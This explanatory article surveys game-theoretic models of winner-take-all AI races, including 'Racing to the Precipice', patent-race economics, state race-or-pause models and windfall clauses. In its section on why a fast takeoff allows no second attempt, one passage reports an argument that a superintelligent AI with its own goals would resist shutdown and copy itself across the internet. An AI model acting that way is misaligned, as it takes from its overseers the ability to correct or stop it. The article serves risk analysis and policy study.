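# Winner-take-all race models of AI catastrophe under fast takeoff

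## What is a winner-take-all AI race, and why would a fast takeoff create one?

A winner-take-all AI race is a contest between research teams, firms or states to build very powerful AI, in which the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize. Since 2013, researchers have studied such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their main worry is that developers who all understand the danger and would prefer to be careful could still cut safety work to get ahead, and so cause a catastrophe that hurts all of them, including the winner.

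Some heads of AI companies describe their own position in much this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down on both sides is very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*.

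Developers who prefer care can still end up acting hastily. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between care and haste. A hasty project always finishes before a careful one, but it causes a catastrophe one time in five, while a careful project never does. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, began this family of models and provides the scale for the outcomes. Winning safely is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0 (a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own) to 1 (it is as bad as catastrophe). With e at 0.5, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first and B's second.

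| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **A hurries** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60 |

If both are careful, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. If only A hurries, A always wins and gets 1 four times in five, an average of 0.8, while B gets 0.5 four times in five, an average of 0.4. If both hurry, each averages 0.60, a fifth less than if both are careful.

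If B is careful, A gets 0.80 by hurrying and 0.75 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 0.60 by hurrying and 0.40 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own, is for both to hurry. Both are then worse off than if both had been careful, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent instead of zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint restraint. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers could reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others' latest reductions.

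A small change in e changes the game. At e = 0.3, two careful developers get 0.85 each, and one that hurries while the other stays careful gets only 0.80, so neither has a reason to hurry if it expects the other to stay careful. But if one hurries, the other gets 0.68 by hurrying too and only 0.56 by staying careful. Joint haste is therefore also an equilibrium, and fear alone can lead to it, because A should stay careful only if it is at least 71 percent sure that B will. This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other shows it, and races only for fear that the other will race. It fits what Hassabis and Amodei said rather better than the prisoner's dilemma does. With these numbers, the border between the two games is at e = 0.4, and a fast takeoff matters largely because it can push developers across that border.

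### How a lead of months becomes a lead in power

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a gradual one many years. Usage varies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff "fast" only if it took minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it took months. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which then help more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this loop are arguably already visible in the work coding agents do for AI engineering. They also give the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much.

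Bostrom's book asked whether a single project could emerge from a takeoff able to dictate the future. He calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects big enough to make "complete world domination" possible. His definition doesn't specify how to recognise such a lead. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) offers a more specific version, in which the holder has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. The outcome is unipolar if one actor gains such an advantage and uses it to become dominant, and multipolar if power stays spread among several actors. A multipolar outcome might not last. In the 2023 paper, a treaty might halt the leading systems short of a decisive advantage, but a later shift of power could still produce a single ruler.

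Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for a reading group, explains why Bostrom thinks the speed of takeoff decides between these outcomes. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much that lead matters depends on how much progress happens during it. If progress accelerates, a project that enters takeoff just behind the leader may be far behind by the time the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

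The economist Gan (2026) quantifies a takeoff of this kind in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. For the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and about 15 of those are spent reaching the halfway point. A follower on the same path three months behind would therefore be only at the midpoint when the leader finishes, and a follower one month behind would be at about three quarters of the scale. If capability rose evenly over the 18 months, a three-month lead would be worth a sixth of the scale. If it rose evenly over ten years, the same lead would be worth a fortieth.

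Gan offers these as scenario inputs, not as estimates of any company's progress. They show that acceleration near the end of a takeoff matters as well as its total length. A modest lead still grows large in a takeoff of a year and a half, which is not especially fast by the definition above.

A lead in AI capability does not necessarily let a developer or state dominate its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, between states, a decisive lead would require AI that can undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If AI instead spread gradually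 through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, they see no guarantee that the leading state would gain a decisive military advantage. In a guest passage in Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that new technologies usually diffuse, so anyone who predicts a decisive advantage from AI needs to explain why AI is unusual.

Developers need only expect such an advantage, though, to have an incentive to race. A developer can accept second place if it expects the runner-up to finish slightly behind, with a healthy business and a say in what happens next. But if it expects the winner to be able to dictate terms to everyone, it can accept second place only if it trusts the winner's aims. This expectation of dominance raises e in the payoff table, which can turn a game in which mutual care would hold into one in which each developer does better by hurrying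 whatever the others do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump expressing the expectation: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They warn that worries about a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

### One finish and no second round

A large prize creates hard competition in any field, but most fields survive it because firms can learn from one mistake before they make the next. A carmaker that ships faulty brakes faces lawsuits and a recall, then puts better brakes in its next model, and its rivals learn from the episode too. Repeated competition also lets a firm respond in the next round when a competitor skimps on safety, and the expectation of a response may deter both from skimping.

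A fast takeoff that ends in a decisive advantage removes both kinds of repair. Armstrong and colleagues model this by reducing AI development to a single event. One team finishes first, and its level of safety alone determines the odds of catastrophe. No team gets a second attempt. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) therefore class the model as a static game, in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions.

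One argument for this picture of a fast takeoff concerns the technology. Rendall and colleagues hold that a superintelligent system with goals of its own would resist shutdown and could copy itself across the internet, so people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. The time to do so could also be short. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger in his 18-month takeoff falls in the second half of the capability scale, which is covered in the last three months. A developer that first saw signs of trouble at the midpoint of that scale would have three months to understand them, persuade its rivals and change course. And if the winner is far ahead, no rival has an AI system strong enough to contain the winner's mistake.

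Still, a race with a single finish is an idealisation. In Gan's model, danger builds up month by month, and the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can watch each other, pause and start again. These differences matter a good deal to the results, because the case for reckless haste is strongest when nobody has time to respond.

There are two distinct stories about how failed coordination could end in disaster. In one, a few developers race for a single prize, each cutting safety to win it, and the winner's only attempt goes wrong. In the other, many firms and states compete for years with no final prize, each gradually handing more control to AI systems because they would fall behind if they held back. The damage accumulates from steps that each looked tolerable.

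### From patent races to shared catastrophe

The mathematics of winner-take-all races predates concern about AI races. Economists developed it in the late 1970s and the 1980s to study firms competing for a patent, where the first to make the discovery takes the reward.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which identical firms each make one investment in research. Each firm's completion date is random, but firms that spend more finish earlier on average, and the first to finish wins the whole prize. A firm's chance of being first is its own rate of discovery divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. Each firm therefore raises its own chance partly by lowering the others' chances, and has no reason to account for their loss. As a result, every firm spends more than would be best for the industry as a whole, and too many firms enter.

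Loury's contest is not quite a race, because a firm's past research doesn't affect its present chances, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let experience accumulate. In their model, the prize would cover one firm's research costs, but not the costs of two firms that both continue to the end. If the firm with less experience can never overtake, an arbitrarily small head start decides the race. The leader will be first to reach the point where staying in is worthwhile even against a rival. The follower foresees that it would have to quit then, so it quits at once. Competition revives when overtaking becomes possible, either because the research has several stages and the follower may get lucky in an early one, or because firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Firms that are nearly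 even then compete vigorously, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in a race with technological uncertainty. The leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap closes.

Firms in a patent race risk losing money. A firm that gives up stops paying for research and faces no further risk from the race, and while the contest may be wasteful, the public gets the invention sooner. Models of AI races keep the prize for the first to finish but add a danger that all the racers share. Fudenberg and Koh say their work differs from the patent literature in that research creates a common hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet.

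With that addition, a developer that drops out of the race can still be killed by the winner's carelessness. Haste also becomes harmful to others as well as wasteful. Each developer in Gan's model gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. Yet the shared danger also gives every developer a reason to hold back that competitors in a patent race don't have. Whether that reason outweighs the prize depends on the numbers, and *Racing to the Precipice* was the first attempt to work them out.

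## How does "Racing to the precipice" turn competition into catastrophe?

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2013 and as a journal article in 2016. Each of n developers has a capability, which stands for how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. Capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to μ. Each developer then picks a level of safety, s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no danger), rather than choosing only between care and haste. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the developer with the highest score wins.

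The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. As in the two-developer game above, a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a catastrophe.

The parameter μ determines how much ability counts compared with corner-cutting. Going from full safety to none adds one point to a developer's score. That point is twice the gap between the weakest and strongest possible developers if μ is 0.5, and a fifth of the gap if μ is 5.

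How much developers cut safety depends on what they know about capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three cases. In the first, no developer knows any capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people had a good idea of their own resources but did not know how hard AI would be or which approach would work. In the second, each developer knows only its own capability, and in the third, each knows everyone's.

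### Nobody knows who is ahead

With no information to tell them apart, all developers choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one considers cutting its safety level by a small amount, ε.

The cut raises the developer's score by ε, and so its chance of winning by about ε/μ, however many rivals it has. A win is worth s to the developer, because it gets the prize only if nothing goes wrong. A rival's win is worth (1 − e)s to it. The difference is es, so the higher chance of winning gains the developer es × ε/μ on average. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which lowers its average payoff by ε/n.

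Developers keep cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal at the equilibrium safety level, s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and everyone chooses full safety.

Suppose there are two developers, with e = 1 and μ = 1, and both start at full safety. If one cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its expected payoff rises by about 0.01 because it is more likely to win, and falls by 0.005 because winning is now riskier, so it makes the cut. At s = 0.5, winning leads to catastrophe half the time, so a further cut adds only 0.005. That no longer exceeds the loss, so both developers stop there, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent.

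The race therefore reduces safety precautions without eliminating them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a version of the model more loosely and wrote that it might lead to minimal precautions. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a later instalment of the reading group on his book, explains why that need not follow. A developer that takes no precautions is competing for a world that would be worth nothing if it won, so it would often do better to accept a smaller chance of winning a more valuable one.

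### Each developer knows only its own capability

A developer that knows its own capability, x, can base its safety level, s, on it. In equilibrium, it devotes a fixed share, k, of its capability to safety, so s = kx until s reaches its maximum of 1. The most capable developer still has the highest score and wins.

With two developers, one with capability x wins if its rival is less capable, which has probability x/μ. If it cuts its safety by ε, it also beats a slightly more capable rival. That rival puts a fraction k of its extra capability into safety, so the developer can now overtake any rival less than ε/(1 − k) ahead in capability. This raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ), and each added win is worth ekx more to it than losing. But it also loses ε in the cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε × x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives ek = 1 − k, so k =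 1/(1 + e). With n developers, the same steps give s = x/(en − e + 1).

At e = 1, each of two developers thus spends half its capability on safety. Strong developers are fairly careful, but weak ones are reckless because they can win only by taking risks and, since they seldom win, give up little by taking them. If μ = 1, the winner's capability averages two thirds and its safety one third, so the chance of catastrophe is 67 percent.

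### Everyone knows everyone's capability

When all capabilities are public, only the top two developers matter. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the second developer has 0.6, and e is 0.5. The capability gap is then 0.2.

If the leader chooses full safety, the second developer can win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. Winning is then worth almost 0.8 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5, so it undercuts. If the leader comes down to 0.6, the second developer has to go just below 0.4 to win. It still undercuts, because winning is worth almost 0.4 and letting the leader win is worth 0.3. If the leader comes down to 0.4, the second developer has to go below 0.2, so winning is worth less than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win, and it no longer gains by undercutting.

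The leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, since it would lose the race with a higher level and add danger for no benefit with a lower one. In general, for a rival facing a leader with safety s, undercutting is worth s minus the gap, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival gains by undercutting only if es is larger than the gap, so the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as e. Developers further back would have to cut safety even more to win, so they have less reason to try.

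Other outcomes also meet the definition of a Nash equilibrium when e is below 1. If the second developer in this example held its safety at 0.1, the leader could not go above 0.3 without losing. But the second developer would then risk winning, which is worth 0.1 to it, when losing to this leader is worth 0.15, so the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues report is more sensible.

The most capable developer still wins the race, but its precautions leave a 60 percent chance of catastrophe. It takes fewer precautions because of what its rival could do, even though the rival never does it.

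### The chance of catastrophe

Averaging over all the capabilities that developers might turn out to have gives the following formulas.

| What developers know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
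| Everyone's capability | gap/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

For two developers, they work out like this.

| | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **e = 0.5, μ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |

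The racers lose from competition too. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and give a developer's average payoff before anyone knows who is strongest. This payoff is the average level of safety multiplied by what the developer would get, on average, from a race with no danger. Two developers with e = 1 would average 0.5 each if both were completely safe. If μ = 1 and all capabilities are public, they average 0.17 each. Competition reduces each developer's average payoff by two thirds without improving either's chance of winning.

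The first column is the safest in every row, a pattern Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A developer that knows nothing about its position has to choose one safety level for all the positions it might be in. Once it knows more, it can take risks exactly where they benefit it, such as when it knows it is weak or that it leads with a rival close behind.

The order of the other two columns can change. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each developer knows only its own. A leader chooses full safety if it can see that its rival is at least 0.5 behind, which happens a quarter of the time. A developer that knows only its own capability chooses full safety only if that capability is at least 1.5, but the maximum is 1. At μ = 2, capabilities of 1.5 or more are possible, and the order reverses again.

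The difference grows as μ gets large. When developers know only their own capabilities, a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, so all n developers must have low capability. The chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When capabilities are public, danger requires only that the top two developers have similar capabilities, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

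Armstrong and colleagues tentatively conclude from this that developers might share what they know where both μ and enmity are low, and keep it secret where either is higher. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that any agreement needs. Later models, in which a small lead does not guarantee victory, considerably complicate the result on information.

### Skill, enmity and the number of developers

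A higher μ lowers the danger in all three cases, because dropping a precaution adds less to a developer's chance of winning. As μ approaches zero, all developers become equally capable, the slightest cut in safety decides the race, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ directly, since it depends mostly on the technology. They suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks does little to speed up development.

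Lower enmity also reduces the danger in every case. "Racing to the precipice" identifies more room for action here, and its suggestions include building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects.

The number of developers has a less uniform effect. If nobody knows any developer's capability, more developers means more danger unless μ is high enough for full safety. Each developer's chance of winning falls as rivals join, so its own recklessness is less likely to cause a catastrophe, while the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same. If all capabilities are public, more developers also means more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With n developers, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), so it falls from a third of μ with two developers to a sixth with five. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two developers to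 five raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 60 percent when no capabilities are known, and from 42 to 67 percent when all are public.

When developers know only their own capability, the effect of adding developers depends on μ. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two developers to five raises the danger from 56 to 72 percent. At μ = 5, it lowers the danger from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. With five developers, each cuts safety if its capability is below 3, compared with 1.5 when there are two. But at μ = 5, the most capable of the five is unlikely to be below 3, and if it is, it will probably be close to 3, where the cuts are small.

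This exception is narrow because it depends on each newcomer bringing an independent chance of being very capable, which splitting an existing company in two would not do. Armstrong and colleagues say that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow did not remember each other's capabilities. Their main advice is to encourage groups to merge.

The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and lets each firm divide its share between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which raises the risk that the AI causes a catastrophe once someone builds it. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda says in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of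 the three work. With few firms, though, giving each one more resources can make the result safer, because some of the extra goes into precautions. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

The two models differ in their assumptions about what developers have to spend, but in both, crowding is usually dangerous. Neither result justifies letting one company absorb the rest. In 2017, a reader commenting on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum post presenting the 2013 paper, argued that if fewer developers and less enmity are both good, "we should hope for a monopoly on AI". This is correct within the model, because a lone developer has no reason to take any risk. But the model counts only catastrophes. It leaves out any harm from one company controlling such a powerful technology, except through e, which measures what the losing developers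 think of the winner but not what anyone outside the race thinks.

### Which assumptions produce the danger

These formulas don't include the speed of takeoff, but some of the assumptions behind them are hard to defend unless takeoff is fast.

One of these is that developers choose their level of safety only once. A commenter on *AI arms race* objected that a company's investment in safety may change radically during a race, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work could be catastrophic. The commenter therefore doubted that developers become more dangerous by learning about their own progress. This doubt seems fair for a race of several years, but it has less force if leaders become worried only a few weeks before the finish.

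Another commenter there noted that companies already compete to have the best AI at each stage, because intermediate systems are useful in themselves. A reader raised a similar objection to *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), a forum post written with help from the forecaster Nuño Sempere. The reader thought the real pressure came from the steady rewards for slightly stronger AI, and suggested modeling a game of hundreds of rounds, each of which gives developers money and power in proportion to their investment in capability. The post's author agreed that this case was important, and added that a fast takeoff might then be safer than a slow one if developers knew it was coming. If the danger comes from many small rewards along the way, a faster takeoff would leave fewer of them, which is the reverse of what the single-prize model suggests.

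The 2018 post itself is about a different assumption, that the highest score wins for certain. This creates what its author calls a cliff. A developer just behind the leader can give up a sliver of safety and go from certain defeat to certain victory, and no sliver of added danger is large enough to outweigh that. The author shows that if extra effort only improves the odds of winning, the decision depends on a comparison of rates. A developer should move resources out of safety only if

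(relative fall in its chance of a safe result) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins instead).

This rule gives the 2013 equilibrium for developers that know nothing. Cutting safety by ε lowers the chance of a safe result by a fraction ε/s and raises the chance of winning by a fraction nε/μ. The ratio of the two is μ/(ns). Since all developers are equally safe, the relative loss from a rival's victory is e, so under the rule a developer keeps cutting as long as μ/(ns) < e, or equivalently s > μ/(en). Without information, a cut raises the chance of winning gradually rather than all at once, which is why the uninformed race is the safest of the three. The rule also applies when rivals are not equally careful. If a rival is so much safer that its victory is worth more on average than one's own, the relative loss is negative, and no gain in speed justifies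 a cut.

The actual steepness of the slope is an empirical question. A commenter who had summarised the post in the Alignment Newsletter argued that such cliffs mostly do not exist, because nobody is sure who will win and because a developer that comes second can probably still capture a lot of value. The second reason would fail in a fast takeoff that gave the winner a decisive strategic advantage, though the first might still hold.

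The model's result also depends on the assumption that each point of safety reduces speed by one point, from the first precaution to the last. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that the tradeoff is so simple. Customers might reward careful companies, many AI researchers care about safety for its own sake, and systems that work closely with people over long periods might have to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. A participant in the reading group replied that attention should go to cases where incentives do not already favour safety, since the others need no help. This is a reasonable way to allocate effort, but it does not answer Brundage's doubt about how well the model describes the actual race.

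Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a developer can always remove all danger by giving up one point of score, however powerful the AI and however little anyone understands it. This assumption produces the zeros in the table. If the most careful project possible still had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, every zero would become 10 percent, and ending the competition would not reduce the risk below that. The assumption makes catastrophe look like a failure of coordination alone, when part of the risk could come from nobody knowing how to build the system safely.

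In the model, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of catastrophe. A reckless developer that finishes second does no harm, even if it finishes the next day. This assumption fits a takeoff in which the first system determines the outcome. If two developers with safety levels of 0.5 both finished, and each AI carried its own independent risk, the chance of catastrophe would be 75 percent instead of the model's 50. A reader of *AI arms race* imagined a thousand developers, several of whom would finish together and divide the world between their AIs. The reply was that such worlds are among the hardest to reason about.

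As another reader of the post complained, none of these assumptions is specific to AI, and the mathematics would be the same for a "super death ray of doom". A defender of the paper answered that AI has unusual stakes, since a safe winner gets everything and an unsafe one ruins everybody. The reader pointed out that the model assumes less than this. The winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, which describes bioengineering or the race for nuclear weapons equally well. The defender replied that coming second in a nuclear arms race "is not so bad". He or she conceded that the model fits many problems, but still suspected that it fits AI more naturally than most. In the 2016 abstract, which is more guarded than the 2013 one, Armstrong and colleagues say that their results point the way to safer development if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

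## How large must the prize be before racing is rational?

The 2013 model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and the value of catastrophe at 0, so it has no separate number for the size of the prize. A prize ten times as valuable changes nothing if catastrophe becomes worse in the same proportion. The developers' choices depend on e, the gap in value between winning safely and losing safely, divided by the gap between winning safely and catastrophe.

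*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states racing to build superintelligence and represents these stakes with two numbers, W and C. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W and catastrophe is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes all). C can be any size. If W is 1 and C is 9, the drop from losing safely to catastrophe is nine times the drop from winning safely to losing safely.

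These are the 2013 payoffs on a different scale. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or dividing every payoff by the same positive number, never changes which of two gambles a developer prefers. Adding C and then dividing by 1 + C puts victory at 1, catastrophe at 0 and safe defeat at 1 − W/(1 + C). Therefore

e = W/(1 + C).

This conversion is our own derivation from the two sets of payoffs, not a published result. We can also read e as the largest chance of catastrophe that a developer would accept to turn a certain safe defeat into victory. A safe defeat is worth 1 − e, and a victory with a chance p of catastrophe is worth 1 − p, so the two are equal when p = e.

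For two developers with public capabilities and μ = 1, the 2013 formula for the chance of catastrophe simplifies to e − e²/3. When W = 1, it gives these results.

| C | e | Chance of catastrophe | Chance × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.87 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.99 |

Developers who think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as losing therefore run a 10 percent risk of it instead of 67 percent. But the average damage to each developer, shown in the last column, rises towards 1, which is the difference between winning and losing. As catastrophe gets worse, developers reduce its probability only in proportion, so the race still does each of them about as much damage, on average, as the prize is worth. People outside the race may fare worse, because C measures only how bad the developers think a catastrophe would be.

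Benefits that reach everyone also count against racing. Suppose safe AI would cure diseases in both the losing and the winning country, and this is worth 8 to each side on the same scale. The values of victory and safe defeat both rise by 8, and with W = 1 and C = 1, e falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A huge prize can therefore make developers careful if most of it doesn't depend on who wins.

When W is 1, a C above 1 means an e below 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues already allowed this in their 2013 model, though Roussel and colleagues present a C above 1 as a departure from it. The new results in the 2026 paper come from its changes to how states choose and how a winner emerges.

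### Two states that can race or pause

Each state in the model either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, its AI causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and if a pausing state wins, there is no danger. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more.

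A lead improves a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−capability gap ÷ uncertainty)).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 percent when the states are level and gets steeper as uncertainty falls. Racing against a pausing rival gives a state an extra 0.15 of capability, equal to the amount of safety it gives up. If the states are otherwise level and uncertainty is 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

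The four possible results depend on which choices are stable. In "safe harmony" both states pause, and in "preemption" both race. In "trust", a trust dilemma, both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races.

Suppose first that the rival pauses in an even race with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. If a state pauses too, it wins safely half the time. If it races, it wins 82 percent of the time, which splits into a 69.5 percent chance of a safe victory and a 12.3 percent chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore raises the chance of a safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3, so it is worthwhile only if C is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6.

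Pausing achieves much less if the rival races, because the rival will probably win anyway. A pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 percent, while the state's own chance of a safe victory falls from 42.5 to 18.2 percent. Giving up 24.3 points of safe victory to avoid 2.7 points of catastrophe makes sense only if C is above about 8.9.

Below 1.6, then, racing is best whatever the rival does, and preemption is the only stable result. From 1.6 to 8.9, each state should match what it expects of the other. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival is racing. For any even race, these thresholds are

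C = W × (1 − exp(−0.15 ÷ uncertainty)) ÷ 0.3 − 1

and

C = 0.85 × W × (exp(0.15 ÷ uncertainty) − 1) ÷ 0.3 − 1.

| W | Uncertainty | A joint pause is stable above | Pausing is always best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |

The first two rows describe the same values of e. In both, a joint pause becomes stable when e falls below 0.39, and pausing becomes best whatever the rival does when e falls below 0.10. A state should therefore always race if it would accept more than a 39 percent chance of catastrophe to turn defeat into victory, and never race if it would accept less than 10 percent. Higher uncertainty raises these limits to 0.57 and 0.32 because racing then improves the odds of winning by less.

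Subversion requires a clear leader. Suppose that one state is ahead by 0.2, with W at 1, C at 2 and uncertainty at 0.1. If both states made the same choice, the leader would win 88 percent of the time. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and that gain is worth the danger to it. The leader still prefers to pause, because racing as well would raise the chance of catastrophe from about 6 percent to 15, and it already has a 62 percent chance of a safe victory.

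### How much the thresholds depend on the set-up

A joint pause looks easier to sustain in this model partly because the only alternative is a large, fixed cut in safety. Roussel and colleagues defend the two-way choice as closer to how governments decide, and suggest that a middle option might be rational under very specific circumstances. Their equations imply that such an option would matter a good deal. In the even race with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, a state facing a pausing rival would gain from cutting its safety by one point unless C was above about 3.8. For smaller cuts, this threshold approaches 4. So when C is between 1.6 and 4, two states might both refuse to race outright, yet each be tempted to cut its safety slightly.

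Changing the assumed 15 percent risk from racing moves the two thresholds in opposite directions. If the risk is 5 percent, the threshold is about 2.9 for racing against a rival that is already racing and about 5.2 for breaking a joint pause. If the risk is 30 percent, the thresholds are about 0.6 and 21. A riskier race makes a joint pause easier to keep but makes it much harder for a state to pause alone, because in this model a more dangerous race is always a faster one. A state that paused while its rival raced at 30 percent risk would win only about 5 percent of the time, so it could do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

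Roussel and colleagues describe uncertainty as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Their formula doesn't quite represent that, since the two states' chances of winning always add to 100 percent. Higher uncertainty makes the result more random, and helps the follower as much as it hurts the leader. To represent doubt about feasibility, the formula would need to include a chance that neither state succeeds.

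The model also makes pausing unusually attractive. If both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk of catastrophe and the full value of the prize. This describes very careful development better than a ban. A government would see less benefit in pausing than these numbers imply if it expected a moratorium to delay the prize for decades, or expected even careful development to remain dangerous.

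It is harder to say whether real governments are anywhere near the thresholds. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, though they concede that competition still dominates. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence. As evidence, they cite open letters by leading researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023.

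This evidence shows growing concern, but we can infer little about C from it. A poll can show that people think a catastrophe is more likely without showing how bad they think it would be compared with losing to a rival, and the model treats these separately. C is also measured relative to the prize, so if governments have come to see AI as both more dangerous and more decisive for national power, the two changes could cancel out.

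### Giving away part of the prize

Since e depends on how much better winning is than losing, developers can lower it by agreeing in advance to share the winnings. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinary profits to the common good. Under its suggested definition, a windfall would be annual profits of at least about 1 percent of the world's economic output, now more than a trillion dollars. The share of each additional dollar that a firm owed would rise with its profits, up to half.

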